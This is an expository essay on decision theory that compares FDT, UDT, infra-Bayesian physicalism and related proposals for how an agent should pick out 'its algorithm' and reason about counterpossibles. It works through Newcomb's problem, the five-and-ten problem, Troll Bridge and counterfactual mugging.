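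A new description also doesn't change anything in the world. If the player stops thinking of herself as a full set of memories and starts thinking of herself as a few short steps, more things count as her, but her brain works as it did before, and what the predictor did at seven o'clock stays the same. If selecting an algorithm only means selecting a description, it cannot help to fill box B.

### Acting on a match without defining sameness

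Pragmatic FDT, a proposal from July 2026, does not define when two algorithms are the same. Under this proposal, the agent should look for a match between her decision process and something else in the world, and act on it if she can gain by doing so.

The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends and its expected value. She then looks for processes that plausibly match her own. For each one, she works out the best she could do if her choice also fixed what that process does, taking into account the probability that the match is real. If the best of these results beats the CDT act's expected value, she chooses the act that leads to it. Otherwise she takes the CDT act.

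Let *f* be the player's decision process and *g* the other process. They match here if there is a reversible translation *s* of inputs and a reversible translation *t* of outputs such that *g*(*s*(*x*)) = *t*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x* in the relevant range. For MacAskill's calculators, *s* leaves the input alone and *t* changes the sign, so they match whatever the foreign sign means. The relevant range can be narrow, so the player and her near-copy match at 99 percent even though they differ at 60 percent.

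Suppose the player thinks that box B is empty unless the predictor's model tracks her choice. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model tracks her perfectly, taking one box is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Taking one box is better as long as that chance is above 0.1 percent. As the chance falls gradually, her best choice switches at that point, much as it does with the hotels.

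So a lot depends on how she estimates this probability. The proposal relies on ordinary methods, such as comparing code, looking for an input on which two processes differ, and testing a predictor's record with randomised trials. Suppose the predictor reads a gene that has a 99.9 percent correlation with two-boxing. To claim a match, she would need to see the gene change with people's decisions. She has no such evidence, so she takes both boxes, as she does when the predictor bases its prediction on a fixed nationality. She can also ignore the US economy, because nobody has proposed a usable match between it and her brain.

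This deals fairly well with the worry about arbitrary interpretations, because an interpretation she can't exploit won't affect her choice. But the claim that a match is real still has to mean something. Her tests can show that two processes agree on many inputs. She wants to know what the predictor would have done if her own process had given a different output for the *same* input, and no test of a deterministic process can show her that.

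The proposal also makes the right choice depend on how good the agent is at finding matches. Its author accepts that agents with different abilities may legitimately decide differently. For example, a player who could reliably detect whether she was inside the predictor's simulation would take one box if she was and both if she wasn't. A match is also useless to the agent if it brings no gain. If two exact copies would both hunt stag anyway, neither has any reason to care that they are copies. Pragmatic FDT therefore helps an agent decide when a resemblance is worth acting on, but it leaves open which algorithm she is.

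### Reasoning from "S outputs X"

Wei Dai's UDT avoids this search for matches. A UDT agent reasons from "S outputs X", where S is its own source code, to what follows in the world. In a forum discussion, Dai points out that the agent therefore never has to determine whether some object in the world implements S. The forecast follows logically from "S outputs X" if the predictor's procedure includes a step whose result must equal S's output, but nothing follows about the forecast if the predictor just looks up the player's nationality.

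The three-line model shows why this is useful. If the agent's description of the world contains only the three lines, "S outputs two boxes" implies nothing about them. If it also includes the predictor testing S and writing the lines to match S's output, a different output implies different lines. In both cases, the agent can reach the right conclusion without asking whether S and the model are the same algorithm or counting its copies. Another participant in the discussion wondered how such an agent could form expectations about what it will observe next, since the obvious method is to count the places where it is running. Dai replied that a UDT agent has no such beliefs because it doesn't need them to make decisions.

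But someone still has to interpret the world when describing it to the agent. MacAskill could ask why one program, and not another, is the right description of a calculator or a predictor. A description of every particle would leave less room for this choice, but in practice nobody could deduce much from it. The form of S also matters. A participant in the same discussion noted that a UDT agent is a program and not just the behaviour the program produces, because how it is specified affects how it decides.

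A human player does not start out with S. Dai says that we have access only to our sensations and memories, and that we apparently need a theory of consciousness to get from these to a description of the object that has them. So he avoids the question of what implements S, but a person still has to find out what S is.

### What the universe is running

In their theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel treat which programs are running as something an agent can have beliefs about. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that a hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical world and about what programs output. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent can use a set of probability distributions when it doesn't know which one to assign. It then judges each policy by the worst expected result in the set.

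To find out whether the universe is running a program, the agent supposes that the program outputs one thing, then another, and compares the resulting probability distributions over how the physical world looks. If the distributions don't overlap at all, the universe is running the program. If they are identical, the agent has no reason to think it is. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap is the upper limit on the probability that the program is not running.

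We can apply this to the player, looking only at box B. If her procedure outputs "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99. If it outputs "two boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01. The two distributions share 0.01 on "full" and 0.01 on "empty", an overlap of 0.02. The universe is therefore running her procedure with probability at least 0.98, even if we leave out her own body. With the nationality predictor, the box is equally likely to be full in both cases, so the distributions overlap completely and the box gives no evidence that anything runs her procedure.

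This seems to be the most direct answer to MacAskill's calculators. The comparison depends on whether the physical world differs between the two cases, not on how anyone interprets a minus sign. The agent can also use this comparison to locate itself. It considers its own source code with a red room as the input, and supposes first that it raises its left arm, then that it raises its right arm instead. If the world differs between these cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

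However, the theory does not count copies of an agent. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine two servers that run the same program in separate rooms, then in one room, and then a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one, so the agent considers only whether the universe is running it on a given history.

The economy example remains partly unresolved. An agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might show it running somewhere, perhaps below the level of quantum fields. In the worst case, then, an unwanted program is always running, so the agent can't meaningfully prefer that it not run. Kosoy considers this the weirdest feature of the theory.

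The answer also depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent is certain what a program outputs, it has no alternative output to compare, and the program counts as running under the theory. Kosoy says that the universe is always running 2 + 2 in this sense. She and Appel ask whether facts about what is running are objective, and they tentatively suggest how they might be. On their suggestion, when an agent learns a fact about a program, that knowledge becomes part of the physical world, and someone else who knows that the agent is rational should accept that the world now contains it.

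Kosoy treats memories as inputs, so the near-copy can run the same source code on a different history. But she makes an exception for false memories. The agent takes responsibility only for choices it reaches through a continuous series of experiences, with the universe running the agent at each earlier step. If somebody implanted the memory of the street performer, the agent treats the near-copy's choice as an outside event it doesn't control.

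All of this assumes that the agent has its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard construction. The player would first have to choose a description of her brain to use instead, and how much detail she included could change whether the near-copy, or the predictor's three lines, counted as running her algorithm too.

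## Keeping the algorithm fixed and varying its output

Suppose the player has settled on a description of her brain, so that "my algorithm" refers to something definite. Under FDT, she keeps that algorithm fixed and varies only its output. Yudkowsky and Soares write this rule as a formula, which makes it easier to check what she holds fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

### FDT's rule

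CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the act with the highest expected value. They disagree about how to work out the expected value of an act the agent may not take. The rules for CDT and FDT look almost the same:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

*P* is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs. *G* is a graph whose arrows show which facts depend on which others, and *x* is her observation, the value of the variable OBS. *V* is the value of the outcome, here in dollars, and E(*V* | ...) is its expected value on the supposition after the bar. "Argmax over *a*" picks the available act *a* with the highest expected value.

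The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates every variable downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Under CDT the agent sets ACT, the variable for what her body does. Under FDT she sets a variable for the output of her decision function given these beliefs, this graph and this observation.

The quotation marks in the formula show that the agent is using the *name* of the output, which she can write without knowing the output, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. Her model therefore contains a name that refers to the model itself. This is harmless, because a standard technique called quining lets a program contain an accurate description of itself.

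In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to the player's act and to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. If she sets the output to "one box", her act matches it, and so does the prediction 99 percent of the time, so her expected payoff is the $990,000 calculated earlier. Setting the output to "two boxes" gives $11,000, so the function returns "one box". Under CDT she would set ACT instead, which has no arrow to the prediction.

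One objection is that a player who has reasoned this far should be 99 percent confident that the box is full, and so should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she doesn't use this confidence to compare her options. To evaluate taking both boxes, she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", in which case the box is probably empty.

The player never selects an algorithm here. The function is the same in both suppositions, and only its output differs. This holds even when an agent doesn't know which function she is running. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes people like smoking, so an agent with the lesion runs one decision function and an agent without it runs another. The agent can't tell which she is, but FDT doesn't let her "choose" to be the healthy one. An agent with the lesion sets the output of the function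 that likes smoking, and the probability *p* that she has the lesion stays the same whatever output she sets. Smoking is then better by *p* × $1,000, since this function controls her act only if she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is contrived to make people choose without knowing their own desires, and they suggest that philosophers drop the example.

FDT holds the function fixed but lets the agent's observations vary. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts a million dollars in box B only if she expects the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. The graph now needs separate variables for the function's output given a full box B and its output given an empty one. The player sees a full box, so she varies the first. If that output is "one box", she expects at least $990,000. If it is "two boxes", she expects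 at most $11,000, because the predictor would probably have left box B empty, even though the player sees that it is full.

### An output the function does not have

A deterministic function has exactly one output for a given input. If the player's function returns "one box", then it can't return "two boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything but 7336. Philosophers call conditionals that suppose something impossible counterpossibles, and the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs are of this kind.

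Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much in working out what would happen if a fixed algorithm had a different output. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of them gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, so for these acts it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

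Adding a little randomness avoids the division by zero, but it can produce a bad answer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and reverses her choice, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose an EDT agent is nearly certain that she will take the $1. She reasons that she would take the $100 only if a ray had struck her, so she expects a net loss of $900 if she takes it. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

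Logic doesn't help either, at least not directly, because anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic (the principle of explosion). Jessica Taylor gives an example. Suppose that 1 + 1 = 3. Since 2 is 1 + 1, we get 2 = 3. But we can also write each 1 as 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, and get 2 = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. The conclusion we reach depends on the order in which we draw the inferences.

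An impossible supposition can also mean several things. The online essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five readings of "6288 + 1048 is not 7336". For example, addition might have a single exception for these two numbers, "1048" might refer to another number, or the right-hand side might be in base 16. Likewise, "FDT recommends two boxes" could mean that the theory has one exception, that the name "FDT" belongs to another theory, or that the laws of logic are different. The contents of box B may differ between these readings.

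People handle ordinary counterfactuals by removing some facts before adding new ones. To work out whether the floor would be dry if the vase had not broken, we must first set aside our knowledge that it broke. A LessWrong commenter used this example to argue that the difficulty is mostly in choosing what to remove, and that we can treat this choice as a matter of design. FDT's graph reflects such a choice, since it separates the function's output from the calculation that determines it but keeps the arrow to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical claim and gives the agent's beliefs supposing that claim is true. With this operator, an agent could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They couldn't define one, so FDT needs the graph.

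They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. An agent who can work out her own output is more like a mathematician after somebody has published a proof. Soares and Fallenstein sound less confident in their earlier paper, where they ask which laws of logic would break if an algorithm returned something it doesn't return, and how this would affect other algorithms. They aren't sure that these questions are meaningful.

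### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty can affect even an easy choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs about what it will get for taking each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

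We would expect it to find no such proof. But consider the statement *Q*: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of *Q*. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. The agent then takes the $5, since $5 is more than $0.
3. *Q* is therefore true. The first half is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic any "if" statement with a false first part is true.
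4. The agent can go through steps 1 to 3 itself. So it can prove that if *Q* is provable, then *Q* is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *Q* is provable, then *Q* is true" can also prove *Q*. The agent therefore finds a proof of *Q* and takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical error. The statement "if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0" is true in the logician's sense only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a statement spurious. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the misleading statement true.

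Demski and Garrabrant admit that making the $10 the default skewed their example. If the agent instead looked for any proof about what the two bills pay and took the better one, the result would depend on the order of its search. An FDT agent with a correct graph would have no trouble, since it would set its output to "take the $10" and see that it gets $10. An agent runs into trouble when it has to derive the consequences of its acts from logic and its own code, which is roughly what it would have to do if nobody had supplied the graph.

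An agent that does whatever it proves it will do is even worse off. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that a proof that such an agent will take some act leads it to take that act. If the agent knows this about itself, then for any act, Löb's theorem gives a proof that the agent will take it. The result is the same whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

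The usual remedy is to make the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. If the agent's reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof, because taking the act would make the proof's conclusion false. The rule also blocks the argument above at step 2. A proof of *Q* leads the agent to take the $5 only if the rule doesn't trigger first. To prove that the rule won't trigger, the agent would have to prove that its own reasoning is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem generally prevents this.

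Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that has this defiance built in. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if the agent follows this policy, this outcome results", and it recommends the first such policy it finds. If the agent proved that it wouldn't follow some policy, it could also prove that following that policy results in the best outcome, because a contradiction implies anything. It would then follow that policy after all. So the agent can't find such a proof about itself as long as arithmetic is consistent.

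The same method can fail on a program that always returns "Low". Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that the program doesn't return "Medium", and therefore easy to prove that the outcome would be worth 3 if it did. The method may then recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if this program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

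The Troll Bridge thought experiment shows that defying proofs has its own drawback. An agent can cross a bridge to collect a reward or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is defying a proof. Suppose the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only because it was defying a proof, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses, although the troll would have ignored an agent that crossed for the reward.

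### Which algorithm "my algorithm" refers to

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek argues that most agents don't need impossible suppositions to follow FDT. He accepts CDT, but grants for the sake of argument that FDT gives the right answers in the standard cases.

His argument depends on an ambiguity. "The captain might have been taller" can mean that the person who is captain might have grown more (the *de re* reading) or that the team might have picked someone taller (the *de dicto* reading). The player's thought "if my decision algorithm had returned 'two boxes'" is ambiguous in the same way. Read *de re*, it is about the particular function she actually uses, and the supposition is impossible. Read *de dicto*, it is about whichever function she would have been using, and the supposition is possible because she might have used a different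 one.

Yudkowsky and Soares intend the *de re* reading. Kocurek replies that this reading matters only for an agent who is certain that she would still have the same algorithm if its output were different. He calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. When it is met, and given some modest assumptions about probability, the two readings lead to the same choices. Few people meet the condition, because few people know what their decision algorithm is. Somebody might learn it from brain scans or years of therapy, or might become so convinced of a decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might meet the condition more easily.

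According to Kocurek, the *de dicto* reading arguably gives the answers that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. He adds Death in Damascus, a case in which Death's appointment book records in advance where each person will die, and you can either stay in Damascus or spend an exhausting night fleeing to Aleppo. If your algorithm had returned "flee", the book would have said Aleppo, so you may as well stay.

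He doesn't check the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the *de dicto* reading seems less suited to it. If the player had been using another algorithm, a predictor who studied her would have studied that one. But her twin wouldn't be using another algorithm just because she was. To conclude that her twin would also have defected, she has to assume that something earlier would have made both of them different. On the *de re* reading she doesn't need this assumption, because both of them compute the function whose output she varies. The *de dicto* reading also has her imagine a different algorithm, as in the FDT′ that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

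Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents who do need impossible suppositions. Some philosophers extend the usual theory of counterfactuals to include impossible worlds. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek credits the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz with the worry that, on any such account, the resulting numbers may not be probabilities. If we suppose that a claim is both true and not true, the claim and its negation each seem to have probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1.

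Kocurek answers that we need to distinguish the agent's "not" from our own. We can consistently describe an agent who accepts both a sentence and what she calls its negation, as long as her "not" works differently from ours. He then suggests that supposing something impossible means trying out a different interpretation of one's own words. The player looks for an interpretation that makes "my function returns 'two boxes'" true, and checks whether it also makes "box B is empty" true.

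The result depends on which interpretations she tries. If she reinterprets only the words for her own function, the predictor's model still returns "one box" and box B is still full, which favours taking both boxes. If she also reinterprets the words for the predictor's model, box B is empty, which favours taking one. Kocurek accepts that his account doesn't settle which interpretations are reasonable. He thinks this depends on context, and that artificial agents might learn from experience which ones lead to good results.

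### Discarding the impossible cases

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use the principle of explosion to help the agent choose. Suppose that FDT in fact recommends taking one box. We can then prove anything, including 0 = 1, from the supposition that it recommends two, but not from the supposition that it recommends one. The essay proposes to call a world contaminated if everything is provable from supposing it, and to discard all such worlds, which would leave only the act that FDT recommends.

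The test uses a standard result in logic, that a system of axioms is consistent if there is at least one statement it can't prove. Finding one such statement is therefore enough to show that a world is clean. The essay notes that nobody has written FDT as a formal system of axioms, that failing to find a proof of consistency doesn't show that a system is inconsistent, and that general limits on what formal systems can prove may get in the way. It describes the idea as interesting but unlikely to work.

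Even a perfect version of the test would apparently do a different job from FDT, because it would detect what a function returns without evaluating that output. If a function always takes both boxes, supposing that it takes one leads to a contradiction, which leaves "two boxes" as the only answer. The test has then found the function's output, but it hasn't shown that taking both boxes is a good idea. We also couldn't define a new decision theory as "return whatever output the test doesn't rule out", because whichever output the theory returned would pass the test.

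### Being uncertain of one's own output

Jessica Taylor describes a view on which the agent has a fixed algorithm and needs no logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that learns that its source code is A. It can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. But it remembers feeling that it could have done Y. If it really could have, there must be a possible world in which A returns Y, even though A returns X as a matter of computation.

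On this view, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before the robot knew what A would return, "I could do Y" was true only in the sense that, for all it knew, it was going to do Y.

The robot can still choose by working out what each act implies, given its beliefs. Suppose it runs on a computer C, and an identical computer C′ is far away. The robot gets 10 points if C′ cooperates, and 1 more if C defects. From its beliefs about the two computers, it can infer "if I cooperate, both cooperate, and I get 10" and "if I defect, both defect, and I get 1", so it cooperates. These are material conditionals, the logician's "if" statements from the five-and-ten problem. They are informative here because the robot doesn't yet know which of them has a false "if" clause.

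In this approach, Taylor explicitly denies that the agent is identical to a computation. The agent only believes that it effectively runs on some computer, so that its actions always match the computer's. Like the physicalist who accepts EDT, the robot can therefore cooperate with its twin without thinking "I am the algorithm".

The main weakness of these conditionals is that they stop being useful once the robot has worked out that it will do X. At that point, every statement that begins "if I do Y" is true, including "if I do Y, something terrible happens". Spurious proofs can then mislead the robot, as they did the agent with the two bills. Taylor thinks the robot can avoid them by doing something else whenever it proves that it will take a particular action, but this makes it vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem.

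Criticising anyone else's choice also becomes hard. Suppose the player takes both boxes and finds box B empty, and a friend who had studied her algorithm knew she would take both. For the friend, every conditional about her taking one box is trivially true, so he can't use any of them to show that she would have done better. One critic replied to Taylor that whoever knows more is more right. If so, the people who understand an agent best are the least able to say what she should have done.

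Taylor also found that such an agent may regret her choices. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives her $1,000,000 if he predicted that she would have paid on heads. If she decides before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10 = $499,995 on average. Once she has seen heads, however, her beliefs imply only that paying loses her $10, so she refuses. This inconsistency and the trouble with judging other agents led Taylor to prefer policy-dependent source code.

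### Deciding as finding out

The discovery view, which *Decisions are not about changing the world* defends, is close to counterfactual nonrealism. If deciding only reveals which world the player is in, it isn't obvious why she should deliberate.

A student who opens an envelope to learn her exam result will find the same mark however she opens it. The player, by contrast, learns her function's output by carrying out the function, which includes comparing $990,000 with $11,000. If she had found no reason to prefer the first figure, this calculation would not have led her to take one box. So she can't infer "it doesn't matter how I think" from "my algorithm already has an output", since her thinking is how the algorithm gets to its output. Discovery can guide a choice in this sense, if she can discover the output only by weighing up the worlds.

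Taylor offered a defender of the discovery view a related way to reconcile the two descriptions. Suppose physics settles exactly what every particle in the player's brain will do next. A coarser description, such as "she is thinking about the boxes", fits many arrangements of particles. Some of these lead her to take one box and others lead her to take two, so the coarse description leaves both choices open. The two levels are compatible as long as physics always produces an outcome that the coarse description allows. The defender accepted this, and agreed that we can usefully say at the coarse level that a person's decision caused something. He objected only to the idea that one exact arrangement of particles could lead to either choice.

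But he also said that he wasn't recommending any way of making decisions. He thought that being able to make decisions would require a freedom that physics doesn't allow, and said he was only observing which worlds have which payoffs. Taylor guessed that he still wanted good advice in everyday life. He replied that of course he did and couldn't help it. These remarks are in some tension with the essay's claim that seeing decisions as discoveries leads people to make better ones.

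If the view is to guide choices, the player needs to know which worlds to compare, and comparing the wrong ones can cost her money. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether she has them and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse.

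Once she has the letter, she can list two worlds, one in which she pays and the house is sound, and one in which she refuses and it has termites. If deciding means finding out which of these is hers, she would prefer to find that she pays, which is also what EDT recommends. But suppose she lists the worlds before any letter arrives, 10 percent of houses have termites, and the predictor never makes a mistake. People who would pay receive the letter whenever their house is sound, so it costs them 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 on average. People who would refuse never pay anything, and both groups have termites equally often. The homeowner is therefore better off as someone who refuses, even though a refuser who gets the letter has termites.

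So the discovery view doesn't by itself determine whether she should pay. Taylor made a similar point when she told its defender that no one has yet worked out how to list the possible worlds for a given problem. She also doubted that the list could always avoid impossible worlds. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. An agent who has calculated the digit knows that one of the two cases is impossible. To work out whether being someone who pays is a good policy, she still has to consider a world in which that digit is different. The defender answered that an agent who refuses to pay lives in the world where she has more money. That is true if she lists only worlds that fit what she now knows, but the homeowner does badly by listing worlds that way.

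Taylor's other objection concerns two players who both choose in this way. Each can give or keep. A player who gives loses 1 point. Player 2 gains 10 points if player 1 gives, and player 1 gains 9 points if player 2 gives.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's points | Player 2's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps | Gives | 9 | −1 |
| Gives | Keeps | −1 | 10 |
| Gives | Gives | 8 | 9 |

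Taylor made the payoffs unequal so that the players can't decide what to do just by noticing that they are identical to each other. To find out what the world is like if she gives, player 1 has to work out what player 2 will do. She does this by simulating player 2, who is simulating her for the same reason, so neither ever finishes.

The defender replied that listing worlds doesn't require simulating anyone. There are four worlds, as in the table, and we adjust their probabilities as we learn about the players. He added that in one possible world the players are in a Nash equilibrium (neither could gain by changing her choice alone), and that each is then indifferent to what the other does. This part of the reply is wrong for Taylor's game. Each player gets 1 point more by keeping, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep and get nothing. Each player also cares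 a great deal about what the other does.

The rest of the reply does avoid the endless simulation, but it leaves player 1 without advice. She needs to know whether her giving is correlated with player 2's, and the table doesn't show this. Taylor noted that the four descriptions leave out what each player thinks about the other, and that including it might bring back the endless simulation.

In a game that Soares and Fallenstein report, one player works out the other's choice before making its own, but doesn't benefit from this. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and relies on the agent to predict this. The agent does so, treats the 9 as settled, and writes 1.

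## Letting the algorithm vary with the choice

FDT leads to impossible suppositions because the agent holds her algorithm fixed and imagines it returning something else. She could avoid them by imagining that she has a different algorithm. An algorithm that returns "two boxes" is possible, and many people's brains presumably run one. An agent who selects her algorithm by deliberation imagines having different algorithms in this way.

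### Having had different source code

Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code is a version of this idea. Her robot read that its source code was A, then did X. To consider what would have happened if it had done Y, it seemed to need an impossible world in which A returns Y. Taylor thinks this is a mistake, because one piece of source code can't produce two different policies. If the robot had done Y, its policy would have been different, so its source code would have been different all along, say B. It would then have read "B" instead of "A", and a world where that happens involves no contradiction.

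We usually assume that what an agent has seen by noon depends only on what it did before noon. Taylor drops this assumption, because what the robot reads when it inspects its code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do afterwards. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier must have led them to write it. Taylor expects this chain to end somewhere, perhaps in different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics.

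Since the supposition is about a whole policy, UDT is the natural decision theory to use. Taylor's agent ignores its observations when it compares policies, but it keeps the results of its calculations. Abram Demski had pointed out that an agent who ignored those too would have no reason to trust its beliefs about which code leads to which behaviour. In counterfactual mugging, Taylor's agent pays the $10, because it judges the policy of paying as it would have before the coin toss. The proposal also makes it easier to criticise other people's choices. The friend who knew that the player would take both boxes can now say that she would have done better as a one-boxer, whatever her actual algorithm returns.

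Spurious proofs do no harm here. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent took the $5 because it proved that it would get nothing for taking the $10. To prove that, it first has to prove something like "source code A takes the $5". Taylor's agent believes that if it takes the $10, its code is not A, so a fact about A is irrelevant to what it would get. It supposes that it runs a program that takes the $10, sees that this program gets $10, and takes the $10. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the rule of defying proofs about its own actions. She is less sure about the Troll Bridge, since a troll could punish some of the odd programs the agent might imagine running.

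### Schwarz's question

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, raised a similar possibility in his published critique, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't see why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Philosophers call this a centred proposition because it is about who the speaker is as well as what the world is like. It could easily be true, since some possible agents do choose A. These agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that their agent is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed in everything she supposes, but he found no reason for this in their paper.

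Schwarz's supposition is about one agent, whereas FDT's is about what FDT recommends to anyone at any time. In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would still prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them. If he supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice is unchanged, and he is better off childless.

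The same feature causes trouble in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the player supposes only that she is the kind of agent who defects, nothing follows about her twin, just as nothing followed about the father, so she has no reason to cooperate. Kocurek's *de dicto* reading of "my decision algorithm" had the same problem. We can clearly suppose that the agent's own algorithm is different, but that doesn't determine what else would have been different.

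Schwarz accepts CDT and thinks that causal decision theorists already let the algorithm vary. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent imagines an impossible scenario in which her act changes but her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing, but not that the prediction changes as well. If he is right, varying the algorithm does not by itself favour one-boxing.

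### Swapping the agent and swapping the models of her

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in their argument against FDT′, in which the agent compares other decision functions and copies the best. Suppose the player does this at eight o'clock, comparing a function that always takes one box with one that always takes both. The predictor scanned the function that makes the comparison, *d*, at seven, and *p* is the resulting probability that box B is full.

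| What the player imagines changing | Value of the one-boxing function | Value of the two-boxing function |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own function | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Her function and every model derived from it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If she swaps only her own function, the predictor's model is still a model of *d*, so the box is equally likely to be full either way and two-boxing wins by $1,000. To favour one-boxing, she has to imagine that every predictor of *d* made its forecast as if *d* behaved like the function she is considering, so she needs the logical counterfactual again. Soares and Fallenstein also insist that the agent imagine every instance of her decision process changing, because otherwise she breaks the logical connections between them.

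This seems right about a swap at eight o'clock. It is less convincing against Taylor, because a player who had always had the two-boxing function would have had it at seven too. The predictor would have scanned that function and left box B empty. Her history would be different but still possible, and the difference would affect the forecast through the scan, which is an ordinary causal process.

The objection is stronger where there is no such process. The player's twin might have independently come to reason as she does. To conclude that the twin's function would have been different if hers had been, the player needs either a common source for their functions or some logical connection between them.

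### Worlds with luckier agents

Taylor's player has to imagine a whole history in which she has different code. Demski doubts that such histories are a good guide to what would happen if an agent took a given act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* states the general difficulty: everything in the real world led to the agent's actual act, so a world in which she acts otherwise must differ in some further way. It says that CDT makes the smallest changes to the real world, EDT makes large ones, and FDT is in between.

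Suppose an agent can go left, which earns 10 points, or right, which actually earns 5. The agent expects its code to go left, so to evaluate going right it considers worlds in which its code goes right. Programmers might write such code only in unusual circumstances, where the rewards are also unusual. Suppose going right earns 5 points in nine tenths of these worlds and 100 in the rest. The agent then expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 points from going right. This is more than 10, so it goes right and gets 5. With these rewards, it makes the same mistake whenever going right earns 100 points in more than about 5.3 percent of the worlds in which its code goes right.

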